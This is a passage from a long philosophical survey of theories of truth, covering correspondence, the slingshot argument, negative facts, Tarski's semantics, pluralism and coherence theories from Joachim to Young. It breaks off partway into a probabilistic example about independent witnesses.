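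Another weak argument against facts is that we normally identify them by using sentences. We can hardly say which fact we mean without using language, and we can also identify a fact without stating it, as Jack does when he mentions the fact that surprised him most at breakfast. The encyclopedia's entry describes the critics as pessimists, who see a resemblance between language and the world and conclude that we have projected the structure of language onto the world. It describes correspondence theorists as optimists, who think that language has its structure largely because of how the world is. Neither inference is reliable in general. We have the word "on" because some things are on others, but we also speak of "the average husband", although there is no such person.

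If a fact is what a true statement states, then facts may simply be true propositions. Russell and Moore held this view, the identity theory of truth, around 1900. It leaves nothing for a true proposition to correspond to, and it implies, awkwardly, that facts are true. It also works only if the proposition that the cat is on the mat contains the cat and the mat themselves. If the proposition consists of concepts, it is distinct from the cat's being on the mat. The phrase "that the cat is on the mat" may be ambiguous, naming a proposition in "the proposition that the cat is on the mat" and a fact in "the fact that the cat is on the mat". The encyclopedia's entry compares the name "Socrates", which stands for different people in "the philosopher Socrates" and "the soccer-player Socrates".

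Young suggests a more modest defence, in which talk of facts is convenient shorthand. A fact is whatever in the world makes a statement true, and the statement itself usually describes it best. On this view, to say that the sentence "Snow is white" corresponds to a fact is only to say that it is true if and only if snow is white. This avoids Strawson's objection because it does not treat facts as a special class of things. But a deflationist could say almost the same, so the defence succeeds by making the theory claim very little. A correspondence theorist who wants to claim more has to say something general about how statements depend on the world.

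### The slingshot

In "True to the Facts" (1969), Donald Davidson grants for the sake of argument that true statements correspond to facts, then tries to show that they all correspond to the same one. Arguments of this kind are called slingshots because a small weapon is supposed to bring down a giant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Slingshot Argument*, a supplement to its entry on truth values, credits Alonzo Church with the first explicit version, in 1943. Church concluded that all true sentences *designate* the same thing. Davidson replaced "designates" with "corresponds to the fact that".

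The argument uses a peculiar kind of description, such as "the x such that x is Diogenes and the cat is on the mat". If the cat is on the mat, exactly one thing fits this description, Diogenes. If the cat is elsewhere, nothing does. Davidson also needs two principles about what we may write after the words "corresponds to the fact that":

- Equivalence: we may replace a sentence with any logically equivalent sentence.
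- Substitution: we may replace a description with any other description of the same thing.

"The cat is on the mat" and "Saturn is the sixth planet" are two unrelated true sentences.

1. "The cat is on the mat" corresponds to the fact that the cat is on the mat.
2. So it corresponds to the fact that (the x such that x is Diogenes and the cat is on the mat) is (the x such that x is Diogenes).
3. So it corresponds to the fact that (the x such that x is Diogenes and Saturn is the sixth planet) is (the x such that x is Diogenes).
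4. So it corresponds to the fact that Saturn is the sixth planet.

Line 2 follows by equivalence, because the long sentence is true exactly when the cat is on the mat. If the cat is on the mat, both descriptions pick out Diogenes and the identity holds. If it isn't, the longer description picks out nothing and the identity fails. Line 3 follows by substitution, because both sentences are true and so both of the longer descriptions pick out Diogenes. Line 4 follows by equivalence again. The same argument works for any two true sentences, so every true sentence corresponds to every fact, and there is only one fact, which philosophers call the Big Fact or the Great Fact. Saying that a sentence corresponds to it would tell us only that the sentence is true.

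The argument fails at the step from line 2 to line 3. Russell argued that a phrase of the form "the so-and-so" is not a name, so the step does not simply exchange two names for Diogenes. On his account, "the so-and-so is F" means that exactly one thing is a so-and-so and that this thing is F. The fact in line 2 is then that exactly one thing is both Diogenes and such that the cat is on the mat, and that this thing is Diogenes. The fact in line 3 is the same except that it involves Saturn instead of the cat. Anyone who thinks that facts about cats differ from facts about planets therefore has no reason to accept the exchange.

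*The Slingshot Argument*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on facts, gives a simpler example. Suppose that Socrates is John's favourite philosopher. It is a fact that Socrates is Socrates and a fact that John's favourite philosopher is Socrates, but only the second has anything to do with John. Descriptions cause similar trouble in statements about necessity. It is necessary that eight is eight, and eight is the number of planets, but it isn't necessary that the number of planets is eight.

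Davidson's defenders could insist that the descriptions work like names and contribute only the man they pick out. This reading makes substitution plausible but equivalence implausible. Line 2 would then mean only that "The cat is on the mat" corresponds to the fact that Diogenes is Diogenes, and no correspondence theorist should accept that.

Some philosophers, including John Searle, reject equivalence anyway. "The cat is on the mat" is logically equivalent to "The cat is on the mat, and Saturn is a planet or it isn't", but one might think that only the longer sentence is about Saturn. The encyclopedia's supplement points out that logically equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so if they correspond to different facts, then different facts can exist in the same worlds. In 1985 Barry Taylor proposed a compromise that allows the exchange only of sentences that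 are equivalent in a stricter sense, which does not count "is identical with" or "the x such that" as part of logic. In that sense "The cat is on the mat" is not equivalent to the sentence about Diogenes. But a correspondence theorist who follows Russell on descriptions can keep equivalence and reject only substitution.

Another reply to the slingshot is that only simple sentences correspond to facts, so lines 2 and 3 correspond to nothing. There are independent reasons for this view, though it may seem desperate as a reply to the slingshot.

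### Negative and general truths

If the cat is in the garden, "The cat is not on the mat" is true. Under the fact definition, it must correspond to some fact, but there seems to be nothing on the mat for it to correspond to. General truths are also difficult to match with facts. If Tibbles and Felix are the only cats and both are asleep, "Every cat is asleep" is true. Yet the facts that Tibbles is asleep and that Felix is asleep do not together guarantee it, since there might have been a third cat that was awake.

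| Account | "The cat is not on the mat" is true because | "Every cat is asleep" is true because |
|---|---|---|
| Russell (1918) | there is a negative fact | there is a general fact |
| Armstrong | the positive facts are all the facts there are | the positive facts are all the facts there are |
| Recursive clauses | there is no fact of the cat's being on the mat | each instance, such as "If Felix is a cat, Felix is asleep", is true |
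| Tarski-style | the cat and the mat, in that order, do not satisfy "x is on y" | whatever satisfies "x is a cat" satisfies "x is asleep" |

Russell accepted negative facts reluctantly, and recalled that he nearly caused a riot when he argued for them at Harvard. The obvious alternative is that positive facts make negative statements true. On this view, "The cat is not on the mat" is true because the cat is in the garden, which rules out its being on the mat. Russell replied that ruling out, or incompatibility, is no easier to understand than negation. To say that two things are incompatible is to say that they are *not* both the case, which looks like another negative fact.

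The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong proposed to replace all the negative facts with one. He thought that besides the ordinary positive facts, there is a second-order fact that these are all the first-order facts. If the cat's being on the mat is not among them, then the cat is not on the mat. The same totality fact excludes a third cat, so it deals with general truths too. The proposal is economical, but the totality fact amounts to there being *no more* facts, and it is hard to see why someone who objects to negative facts should accept this one. The proposal also makes a very local truth depend on a fact about the whole universe, although Jack can see that the mat is empty without considering the rest of the universe.

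Ludwig Wittgenstein and Russell developed a different strategy as part of their logical atomism. They restricted correspondence to the simplest, or atomic, sentences, and explained the truth of other sentences by clauses such as these:

- "Not p" is true if and only if "p" is false.
- "p and q" is true if and only if "p" is true and "q" is true.
- "p or q" is true if and only if "p" is true or "q" is true.

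These clauses are recursive, so we can apply them repeatedly until only atomic sentences remain. They solve the fact definition's problem with disjunctions. "The cat is on the mat or in the garden" is true because "The cat is in the garden" corresponds to a fact, so no disjunctive fact is needed. Wittgenstein's fundamental idea was that words such as "not" and "or" do not stand for anything. However, the fact definition is no longer correct as it stands, since many truths now correspond to no fact. Their truth still depends entirely on which atomic sentences correspond to facts.

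On this account "The cat is not on the mat" is true because a certain fact does not exist. Russell was not satisfied with this, and neither are philosophers who accept the truthmaker principle, that for every truth there is something that makes it true. That principle expresses the thought that truth depends on the world, but so does the weaker principle that there can be no difference in what is true without some difference in what exists or what it is like. A situation with a cat on the mat includes something that a situation with an empty mat lacks, so a correspondence theorist can accept the weaker principle without accepting negative facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on correspondence points out that the truthmaker principle could not define truth anyway, because "makes it true" already contains the word "true".

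Recursive clauses have other problems. Nobody has produced a convincing list of atomic sentences. Wittgenstein treated a general truth as a long, perhaps infinite, conjunction of its instances, but Russell and Armstrong objected that the conjunction leaves out the fact that these are all the instances. And the truth of some complex sentences is not determined by whether their parts are true or false. "If Jack had gone to the window, he would have seen that his shirt was grey" may be true while "If Jack had gone to the window, he would have turned into a cat" is false, even though the parts of both are false. We also have to understand "or" already to understand the clauses, so we can't use them to define "or" and "true" at the same time.

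### Reference and satisfaction in place of facts

Alfred Tarski's work of the 1930s suggested a way to do without even the atomic facts, by breaking sentences into their parts. A name *refers to* an object, and an object *satisfies* a predicate. "Tibbles is soft" is true if and only if the object that "Tibbles" refers to satisfies "x is soft". For predicates with more than one gap, such as "x is on y", Tarski used sequences of objects. The sequence of the cat followed by the mat satisfies "x is on y" when the cat is on the mat. Logical words have clauses as before, but these now apply to predicates. An object satisfies "x is not soft" if and only if it does not satisfy "x is soft". "Everything is soft" is true if and only if every object satisfies "x is soft".

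In a world that contains only a soft cat, a soft mat and a hard tree, "Something is not soft" is true if and only if some object satisfies "x is not soft". An object satisfies "x is not soft" if and only if it does not satisfy "x is soft". The tree does not satisfy "x is soft", so the sentence is true. This explanation refers to the tree and a predicate, but not to any fact, negative or otherwise.

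This approach answers several objections. Strawson allowed that Jack refers to the cat and describes it, and a Tarski-style account needs little more than that. The slingshot argument does not apply, because on this approach no sentence corresponds to a fact. General sentences need no special fact that the listed cats are all the cats, though the clause for "everything" uses the word "every" and so does not explain generality to anyone who finds it puzzling. *On Semantic and Ontic Truth* argues that Frege's claim that truth is indefinable does not conflict with Tarski's definition, because Tarski defined a semantic concept, whereas Frege was concerned with "the True", the thing that he thought all true sentences stand for.

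Philosophers disagree about whether the result is a correspondence theory. Davidson thought in 1969 that satisfaction by sequences was what remained of the idea of correspondence to facts. Hartry Field (1972) thought that Tarski's theory was incomplete without a physical, probably causal, account of reference. For a language with finitely many names and simple predicates, Tarski's method explains reference with a list: "Tibbles" refers to Tibbles, "Saturn" refers to Saturn, and so on. Field compared this to defining valence, a number that indicates how a chemical element combines with others, by listing every element with its number. Such a list could be entirely accurate without explaining what gives atoms their valences. Davidson later replied that reference needs no physical account of this kind, because it is a theoretical notion justified by its role in explaining the truth of whole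 sentences.

If Field is right, the Tarski-style theory explains something substantial about how the truth of sentences depends on the world, and it deserves to be called a correspondence theory. If it only listed what each term refers or applies to, a deflationist could accept it. Because the theory depends entirely on reference, it needs an answer to Putnam's reshuffling argument. It also has trouble with sentences about beliefs. "Jill believes that snow is white" seems to require that Jill and a further object satisfy "x believes y". That object is presumably a proposition or a state of affairs, and these look very like the sentence-shaped things that the theory was supposed to avoid. Russell tried to avoid them in his treatment of Othello's belief.

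### Moral and mathematical truths

Many people who accept that there are facts about cats doubt that there are facts about morality or numbers. Yet "Cruelty is wrong" and "There is a prime number between 8 and 12" seem to be true. If they are, correspondence may account for only some truths. The difficulty remains for a theory that does without facts. On a Tarski-style account, "Cruelty is wrong" is true if and only if cruelty satisfies "x is wrong", and someone who doubts that there are moral facts will ask what it takes to satisfy "x is wrong".

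A correspondence theorist can respond in several ways, and an argument with one moral and one physical premise helps to compare them:

- Anyone who poisons a river acts wrongly.
- Jack poisoned a river.
- So Jack acted wrongly.

The argument is plainly valid, and in the ordinary sense this means that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true.

Noncognitivists say that moral claims are neither true nor false. On their view, the first premise might be a disguised command or an expression of disapproval. But then the ordinary account of validity doesn't apply to the argument, because one of its premises cannot be true. The encyclopedia's entry on correspondence reports that many philosophers think arguments like this one refute noncognitivism. Noncognitivists have tried to develop a logic for attitudes, in which someone who disapproves of all poisoners and believes that Jack is one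 would be inconsistent if they didn't disapprove of Jack. This logic has to cover every kind of sentence that can contain a moral word, including questions and conditionals.

An error theorist holds that moral claims are meant to state facts and that, since there are no facts of the right kind, the claims are all false. The argument about Jack is then valid but has a false premise. Field proposed something similar for mathematics in 1980. On his view, there are no numbers, so it is false that there is a prime number between 8 and 12, but mathematics need not be true for scientists to use it to get from one physical claim to another. The main drawback of an error theory is how much we would have to give up. Also, if "Jack acted wrongly" is false, then "Jack did not act wrongly" is true, and the error theorist has to explain that this does not mean that what Jack did was all right.

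Reductionists accept these truths and hold that they correspond to ordinary facts. Moral truths might correspond to facts about how people in a society behave and what they condemn, and truths of logic to facts about linguistic conventions. The argument about Jack is then no problem, since all three claims correspond to familiar kinds of facts. But a society may condemn the wrong things, and most people think that slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone approved of it. The remaining option is to accept moral and mathematical facts without reducing them to other facts. This also handles the argument about Jack, but it leaves the question of how anyone could know about such facts, since numbers do not act on our senses and it is doubtful whether wrongness does.

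### Pluralism about truth

Pluralists think that in some subjects it is a mistake to look for facts that match true claims. Crispin Wright began the modern debate in 1992, and Michael Lynch developed another version of the view in 2009. On their view, truth may consist in correspondence for claims about cats and rivers, but for moral claims it may consist in coherence with a system of moral beliefs, or in what Wright calls superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if we could come to be justified in asserting it and would remain so however much our information improved.

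The simplest pluralism would make "true" ambiguous, like "bank". The argument about Jack shows why pluralists avoid this. Its premises would be true in different senses, so there would be no single sense in which truth passes from them to the conclusion. Pluralists therefore say that truth is a single property that different properties can realise in different subjects. Wright characterises truth by a set of platitudes, such as that to assert something is to present it as true, and that a claim may be true without being justified. Lynch treats the platitudes as describing a role, and truth as the property of having some property that plays that role. Coherence might play it in ethics and correspondence in physics. The argument about Jack then preserves truth in this general sense.

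That deals with the ambiguity, but it does not ensure that valid arguments lead from truths to truths. Suppose Jack secretly poisoned the river long ago and every trace of the act has disappeared. The first premise belongs to the most coherent moral outlook, and the second corresponds to a fact, although nobody could ever discover it. Since the argument is valid, its conclusion, that Jack acted wrongly, should also be true. But if moral claims must be superassertible to be true, this one isn't true, because nobody could be justified in asserting it. Coherence gives the same result if the outlook includes only beliefs that people could have reason to hold.

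A pluralist can answer that the conclusion is not purely moral, since whether Jack acted wrongly depends on both a moral principle and what happened to the river. Perhaps only general principles are true by coherence, and a verdict on a particular act is true when it follows from true principles together with the physical facts. This answer is reasonable, but it gives correspondence a part in nearly every moral judgement that matters to anyone. The pluralist also has to sort claims into kinds, and the encyclopedia's entry raises doubts about whether this is possible. "Killing is wrong" concerns biology as well as ethics, and "Immoral acts happen in space and time" is hard to assign to any kind. Conjunctions are less of a problem, since "Jack poisoned the river and cruelty is wrong" is true if both parts are and needs no realising property of its own.

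Our use of arithmetic to reason about the world is a problem for a coherence theory of mathematical truth. If there are three cats in the garden and two different cats on the mat, we can use 3 + 2 = 5 to infer that there are at least five cats. That conclusion has to correspond to the facts about cats. If arithmetical truth were only a matter of coherence among arithmetical beliefs, it would be surprising that arithmetic never leads us from true claims about cats to false ones. A partial coherentist could include the results of counting among the beliefs that have to cohere, but then arithmetical truth would depend partly on facts about the things we count.

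Another way to respect the difference between ethics and physics is to locate it in the facts rather than in the nature of truth. Someone who thinks that morality depends on us can say that cruelty is wrong because it conflicts with a coherent system of moral beliefs. That cruelty is wrong is then a fact that depends on minds, and the belief that cruelty is wrong is true because it corresponds to that fact. The correspondence theory does not require facts to be independent of minds. Someone who holds this view must also deal with Jack's undiscovered crime, but they can do so within ethics, by saying that what he did was wrong because it conflicts with the system, whether or not anyone ever knows that he did it.

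Two people may have equally coherent moral outlooks, one of which condemns eating meat while the other permits it. If coherence with either outlook were enough for truth, eating meat would be both wrong and not wrong. Partial coherentists, who explain only some truths, such as moral ones, by coherence, therefore have to say whose moral beliefs count, whichever version of the view they hold. A philosopher who explains all truth by coherence has to say whose beliefs count on every subject.

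## Coherence theories of truth and the question of which beliefs count

A coherence theorist has to decide what relation coherence is, and which beliefs a proposition must cohere with to be true. Philosophers call these beliefs the specified set. On every version of the theory, a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with the specified set. This is an account of what truth consists in, whereas the Vienna Circle argued mostly about how scientists test statements.

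### What coherence is

The simplest proposal is that coherence is consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherence explains why this fails. Suppose nobody has a belief that bears on whether Tibbles slept on the mat one night last March. The proposition that she did and the proposition that she didn't are each consistent with everything people believe, so both would be true, which is impossible.

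Some coherence theorists therefore say that a proposition coheres with a set of beliefs if the set entails it. A consistent set can't entail both that Tibbles slept on the mat and that she didn't. But every belief entails itself, so every member of the set would automatically be true, and what is true would depend entirely on the choice of set. To avoid this, the theorist can require each belief to follow from the *other* members. Brand Blanshard set a standard of this kind. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *A Brief History of Truth*, report that in his perfectly coherent system each judgement would be necessitated by the others.

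Ordinary beliefs rarely meet that standard, and meeting it doesn't guarantee truth. Take these three sentences:

- The cat is on the mat.
- The window is open.
- The cat is on the mat if and only if the window is open.

Each follows from the other two. Suppose we now replace the first two with their denials, so that the cat is not on the mat and the window is not open. Each of the three still follows from the other two. Both sets are as tightly connected as Blanshard could ask, yet they contradict each other. Blanshard had in mind a system that covered everything, which three sentences do not, but the example shows that tight connection does not by itself settle which of two sets is true.

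Another proposal, which the encyclopedia attributes to F. H. Bradley, is that beliefs cohere when they explain and support one another. The existence of Neptune explains both the disturbed orbit of Uranus and the point of light that Galle saw through his telescope. Neither observation entails that Neptune exists, but each makes its existence more credible. This proposal is much closer to how people decide what to believe. But support comes in degrees, so a theorist who adopts the proposal must either say how much is enough for truth or allow that truth comes in degrees too.

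### Whose beliefs

The encyclopedia's entry describes three main choices for the specified set. James Young chose the largest consistent set of propositions that actual people now believe. The entry also counts Putnam's 1981 view as a coherence theory, in which the set is what people like us would believe at some limit of inquiry. Some idealists seem to have chosen the beliefs of an omniscient being.

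Young has to look for a consistent set within what people believe because people contradict one another. But there may be no single largest consistent set. Suppose people believe that the cat is indoors, that the door is shut if the cat is indoors, and that the door is open. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three are not, so there are three largest consistent sets of two beliefs each. Two of them include the belief that the cat is indoors, and the third implies that it is not. The theorist could count as true only what follows from all three sets, in which case it is neither true nor false that the cat is indoors. Or the theorist could keep the beliefs with the most support, but then the size of a set no longer determines which beliefs count.

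If true propositions are those that cohere with human beliefs, whether present or future, some questions will remain unsettled, so the theorist has to give up bivalence. The theorist must also give up realism about truth, assuming that people can always find out whether something coheres with their beliefs. The beliefs of an omniscient being would settle every question. But to be omniscient is to know every truth, so saying that true propositions cohere with an omniscient being's beliefs doesn't explain what truth is. The idealist has to describe this mind, or whatever takes its place, without using the word "true".

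### Joachim's significant whole

Joachim began with the rough formula that anything is true if it can be conceived. To conceive something, in his sense, is to fit it into a "significant whole", in which all the elements help to determine what the others are. This is different from picturing it. Anyone can picture a centaur, but it can't be conceived, because its internal organs would contradict what we know of anatomy. People once called the antipodes, the region on the far side of the earth, inconceivable because they couldn't picture anyone walking about upside down there, yet astronomy makes no sense without the antipodes.

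Coherence, for Joachim, is more than formal consistency, which a careful liar can achieve. It also differs from Descartes's ideal of knowledge, which Joachim compares to a chain whose links are each completely true by themselves and don't change when joined. Joachim's own ideal is "a system, not of truths, but of truth". He thought only one whole could be complete in this way. He called it ideal experience, and held that no human being could ever fully have it.

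It follows that no single human judgement is wholly true, and Joachim defended this conclusion with cases that seem to refute it. A boy learning his tables memorises "3² = 9" as he would the Latin word for "table", while for an arithmetician it may sum up a whole science. Another example is "Caesar crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC". Joachim held that a general with mixed motives led an army across, knowing what this would do to the crisis in Rome, and that no bare crossing of a stream took place. He thought the plain sentence would survive in a full history as a first rough hypothesis survives in an established theory, rather than unchanged, like a pebble in a heap.

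A historian understands more by "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" than a schoolboy does, but Caesar can't have led an army across the Rubicon without crossing it. The full history adds to the plain sentence without correcting it, whereas a rough hypothesis usually needs correcting. Joachim seems to have measured how much a judgement tells us, which does come in degrees, and called this its truth. He also explained error as taking a partial truth for the whole truth. Bertrand Russell pointed out the odd consequence that anyone who confidently asserts that some birds have wings must be in error.

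Joachim did not think his own theory succeeded, and wrote that it suffers "shipwreck at the very entrance of the harbour". To succeed, it would have to explain why the one complete whole includes minds that make mistakes, and why human thought is always about something other than itself. No human theory could fully do so, since every human theory is partial. Because a theory of truth is itself about truth, the most it can achieve is to correspond to its subject. He concluded that "no theory of truth as coherence can itself be completely true". A theory on which no human theory is completely true can apply to itself without contradiction. But this leaves Joachim unable to say how close his theory comes to the truth, since the standard is a whole that nobody has.

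### Whether anyone held the theory

Bradley, whose work inspired Joachim's, thought that correspondence theorists invent the facts they appeal to by cutting reality into pieces. Broad (1914) took him to hold that coherence is the test of truth and that no truth is quite true. On Candlish and Damnjanovic's reading, Bradley thought that truth itself is identity with reality. Only a judgement that took in all of reality could come close to being true, and even it would fall short, because any description divides what is really undivided. To become wholly true, it would have to stop being a judgement and become the reality it was about, which Bradley called thought's "happy suicide".

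Candlish and Damnjanovic (2010), in *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?*, argue that Russell created what is now called the coherence theory. Joachim had said that the essence of truth is coherence, but the label seems to come from Russell's attack on him in 1907. Bradley then adopted the word "coherence" himself. As philosophers now understand the theory, truth is a relation between one truthbearer and others. The British idealists could not have accepted this, because they denied that reality ultimately consists of separate things standing in relations. They thought that truth is identity with reality and that reality is coherent, so it followed that truth is coherent. Damnjanovic and Candlish (2013), in *The myth of the coherence theory of truth*, add that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the theory, and suggest that it may consist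 only of slogans.

That is persuasive about Bradley but less so about Joachim and Blanshard. *A Brief History of Truth*, by the same two authors, reports that both men insisted that coherence is the nature of truth and not only the test of it. The claim that nobody holds the position also doesn't fit Young, who has defended a theory of this kind. So the theory has had real defenders, though perhaps fewer than textbooks suggest. The history also matters because objections to the modern theory may not apply to the idealists, and a modern coherence theorist can't use the idealists' arguments without accepting their metaphysics.

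### From the test of truth to its nature

The idealists could argue for coherence directly from their metaphysics. If reality is something like a collection of beliefs, a belief can agree only with other beliefs. However, an idealist can still hold, as McTaggart did, that a belief is true by corresponding to a particular part of that mental reality. Few philosophers now accept idealism, so most coherence theorists need a different argument.

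Blanshard argued from the test of truth, in a way that the encyclopedia's entry on coherence sets out roughly as follows:

1. Coherence with our other beliefs is the test of truth.
2. If truth were correspondence to facts, even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match the facts.
3. In that case, coherence would not be a test of truth.
4. So truth is not correspondence to facts.

Nicholas Rescher replied in 1973 that line 3 follows only if a test has to be infallible. A pregnancy test, for example, is worth using even though it is sometimes wrong. Blanshard could insist that coherence is an infallible test, but a correspondence theorist has no reason to agree.

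According to Candlish and Damnjanovic, Blanshard also had a deeper worry about the correspondence theory. He held that thinking aims both to grasp how things are and to reach a coherent system that would end inquiry. If truth is correspondence, these are different aims, and he asked why pursuing the second should achieve the first. He thought that seeking coherence belongs to the nature of thought, so we can't switch to another method. The correspondence theory would therefore leave us permanently out of touch with reality.

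Rescher's reply does not fully answer this objection, since even a fallible test must be right more often than chance. But the objection shows only that a correspondence theorist must explain why coherence is evidence of truth. If there were no explanation, we would have reason to worry about our methods, but no proof that truth is coherence. Stern (2004), in *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, suggests where to look for an explanation. He reads Bradley and Blanshard as recommending coherence in inquiry because perception and memory are fallible, not as a way to stop the regress of justification. If Jack and Jill each have a fairly good memory, their agreement about where the cat was is evidence of where it was, whatever truth consists in.

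Even if truth and coherence always went together, they could still be different properties. Dimech, in *A New Approach to the Coherence Theory of Truth*, gives the example of three-sided figures. In every possible world, all and only these figures have three angles, yet having three sides is a different property from having three angles.

Young tries to close this gap with an argument from meaning, which equates the conditions in which a proposition is true with those in which speakers make a practice of asserting it. The detective who is justified but wrong about the butler is already a problem for this argument, and so is the way people learn to speak. A child learns to say "The cat is on the mat" from adults who correct her when the cat is somewhere else. The natural way to describe that practice is to mention the cat. Young can substitute the adults' beliefs about the cat only by assuming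 that nobody can get outside their beliefs, and all the replies to the comparison objection apply to that assumption.

Young's argument also fits badly with his choice of specified set. If speakers can recognise coherence with any beliefs, they can recognise it with their own. But if truth were coherence with the speaker's own beliefs, the same proposition could be true for Jack and false for Jill. Young avoids this by using the largest consistent set drawn from everyone's beliefs, but nobody can survey the beliefs of several billion people. He might answer that speakers recognise coherence with that set imperfectly, by consulting the part of it they know. That is reasonable, but a correspondence theorist can also say that people recognise imperfectly whether the cat is on the mat.

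### The bishop on the gallows

Russell objected in 1907 that a coherent set of false propositions could include "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder". William Stubbs was a Bishop of Oxford who died of natural causes in 1901. A novelist could invent a victim, a trial and a gallows that fit together. If belonging to any coherent set made a proposition true, the novel's account would be as true as the bishop's biography.

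Coherence theorists answer that truth is coherence with a specified set of beliefs, not with just any set of propositions, and nobody believes the novel. The Philosophers' Magazine adds that people who believed whatever they made up would soon be hopelessly incoherent, since they could equally make up that the bishop drowned or that he died from eating too many bananas. Joachim and Blanshard could say that the standards for accepting a belief are part of the system, that they grow stricter as inquiry goes on, and that nobody can swap them for a novelist's. This is a good answer to Russell's objection as he stated it, and it also answers Schlick's objection about fairy tales.

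But this answer makes truth depend on what people happen to believe. Suppose that every record of the bishop burns and a popular film convinces everyone that he died on the gallows. On Young's version of the theory, people would then speak truly when they said so, although the events of 1901 would not have changed. We can say now that they would be wrong, because we believe he died in bed. But they could say the same of us, and the theory provides no reason to prefer our set of beliefs except that it is ours. Taking the specified set to be the beliefs held at the limit of inquiry would not help much in this case, since further inquiry can't bring back burnt records.

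Russell also objected that coherence theorists rely on a more ordinary notion of truth when they choose their set, an objection Candlish and Damnjanovic consider more acute. Ralph Walker developed a similar objection in 1989. Call the set of our beliefs S and the novelist's set N. The coherence theorist prefers S because people believe S, but must then explain what makes it true that people believe S. If it is true because it coheres with S, the novelist can add to N that people believe N, that people believe that people believe N, and so on. Each set then includes the claim that it is the one people believe. Most of us would say the difference is that people do believe S, which is a fact about the world. If that fact makes it true that people believe S, then at least one truth does not consist in coherence.

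Young replied in 2001 that a coherence theorist can accept that there is a fact about which set of beliefs, S, people hold. That fact determines which set is the specified one, but any true proposition, including the proposition that people believe S, is still made true by its coherence with that set. This reply is consistent as long as people are right about what they believe, but sometimes they are wrong. Suppose everyone believes, without realising it, that black cats are unlucky, and everyone also believes that nobody thinks so. Both beliefs could be true together, so both can belong to S. Everything people say about themselves supports the second belief, so on the coherence theory it is true. It follows by the equivalence schema that nobody thinks black cats are unlucky, yet the belief that they are unlucky is in S only because everyone holds it.

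A coherence theorist could reply that a better system would correct the mistake, because a hidden belief explains why people cross the road to avoid black cats. This reply works if people have noticed that they do this. If they haven't, the theorist has to use one standard for what people believe when choosing the set of beliefs, and another when asking what is true. Choosing an ideal set could avoid this conflict, but the theorist would then have to say what makes it true that people would hold those beliefs in ideal conditions.

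### Coherence and the laws of logic

Russell added in 1912 that coherence presupposes the laws of logic. Two propositions fail to cohere if they contradict each other, and this matters only because contradictory propositions cannot both be true. The law of non-contradiction cannot itself be put to the test of coherence, because without the law nothing would count as failing and the test would be useless.

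The encyclopedia's entry argues that a coherence theorist can treat the law of non-contradiction like any other truth. The theorist can support it with the beliefs that people reason and communicate and that they could not do so without something like it. The theorist never has to suppose that the law is false. This defence seems right, and Russell's argument does not show that the theory is inconsistent.

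But the reply works only if there is already a standard for what supports what. Suppose the specified set includes the proposition that it is *not* the case that there is no uranium in some distant region. It follows in classical logic that there is uranium there, but not in the intuitionistic logic that some opponents of bivalence prefer. If coherence is entailment, then whether it is true that there is uranium there depends on which logic we use. We can't settle the dispute by asking which logic coheres with our beliefs, because each side will use its own logic to judge. The coherence theorist can plausibly answer that the correct standard is the one people actually use when they reason, but this again relies on a fact about people to decide what coherence is.

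### Whether snow needs believers

The equivalence schema gives rise to the most serious objection. Frank Ramsey complained in the late 1920s that the theory makes the truth of a belief that A is B depend on how well the belief fits into a system, and not on whether A is B. In 2002 Colin McGinn turned this complaint into an argument that coherence theorists are committed to idealism:

1. The proposition that snow falls from the sky is true if and only if the belief that it does coheres with other beliefs.
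2. The proposition that snow falls from the sky is true if and only if snow falls from the sky.
3. So snow falls from the sky if and only if the belief that it does coheres with other beliefs.

This seems to imply that if there had never been any beliefs, there would have been no snow.

The encyclopedia's entry replies that McGinn takes the schema to mean that the proposition is true *because* snow falls. A coherence theorist denies this and holds that it is true because it coheres with a system of beliefs. But line 3 follows from the first two lines even without "because". The reply shows that beliefs need not make the snow fall, but it does not explain the missing snow.

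A better reply bases the specified set on the beliefs people actually have and uses those beliefs to judge imaginary situations. Just as we can describe in English a world where nobody speaks English, a coherence theorist can use our beliefs to describe a world where nobody believes anything. We believe that snow fell before there were people, and that it would have fallen if there had never been any. Both claims cohere with the rest of what we believe, so the theorist can call them true.

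This reply lets the theorist agree with ordinary opinion about snow, but it makes it harder to see why truth should consist in coherence. Candlish and Damnjanovic point to the common conviction that whatever is true is true because of the way the world is. Theorists who reject this conviction seem to have reduced their own view to absurdity. Those who accept it have to say what "the world" is. If it lies beyond our beliefs, it is strange that it has no part in making them true. If nothing exists beyond the favoured set of beliefs, that set *is* reality, and the theory has become the idealists' identity theory.

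Paul Thagard objected in 2007 that if the world exists independently of our representations, they should aim to describe it and not merely to fit together. The encyclopedia's entry offers the coherence theorist a bold reply, that propositions represent systems of beliefs. To assert that snow is falling is then to assert that this follows from a system of beliefs. This avoids idealism about snow, but only by denying that people who mention snow are talking about snow. It also leads to a regress like the one Kim found in Frege. If asserting a proposition is asserting that it follows from the system, then asserting that it follows is asserting that this claim also follows from the system, and so on, so we would never reach what the speaker originally asserted. The theorist does better to let propositions be about snow and explain separately what makes them true.

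Dimech argues that coherence may be an acceptable description of what all true propositions have in common, but that anyone who uses it to explain what "true" means must accept some form of idealism. A theorist who rejects idealism can settle for the description, which is compatible with the correspondence theory. If the parts of the world fit together, a complete and accurate account of them will too. But an account that fits together need not be accurate. The novel about the bishop is also coherent, so someone who values coherence as a test of truth has to explain why our own beliefs are more likely to be accurate than the novel.

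## Whether coherent beliefs are likely to be true

The novel about Bishop Stubbs fits together because one person wrote all of it. Historians' beliefs about him come from letters, church registers and newspapers, and most of the people who wrote these never consulted one another. If such sources agree, often the best explanation is that they are right. So coherence can be evidence of truth even if truth is correspondence, at least when the beliefs come from separate sources.

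C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis) argued this way in 1946. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone does little to confirm the story, but the witnesses' agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if they weren't telling the truth. He thought memories support one another in the same way.

### Two witnesses and ten suspects

Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Two witnesses each name the culprit with probability r, and otherwise name one of the other nine suspects at random. The witnesses are independent, meaning that once we fix who did it, what one witness says doesn't change the probability of what the other says.

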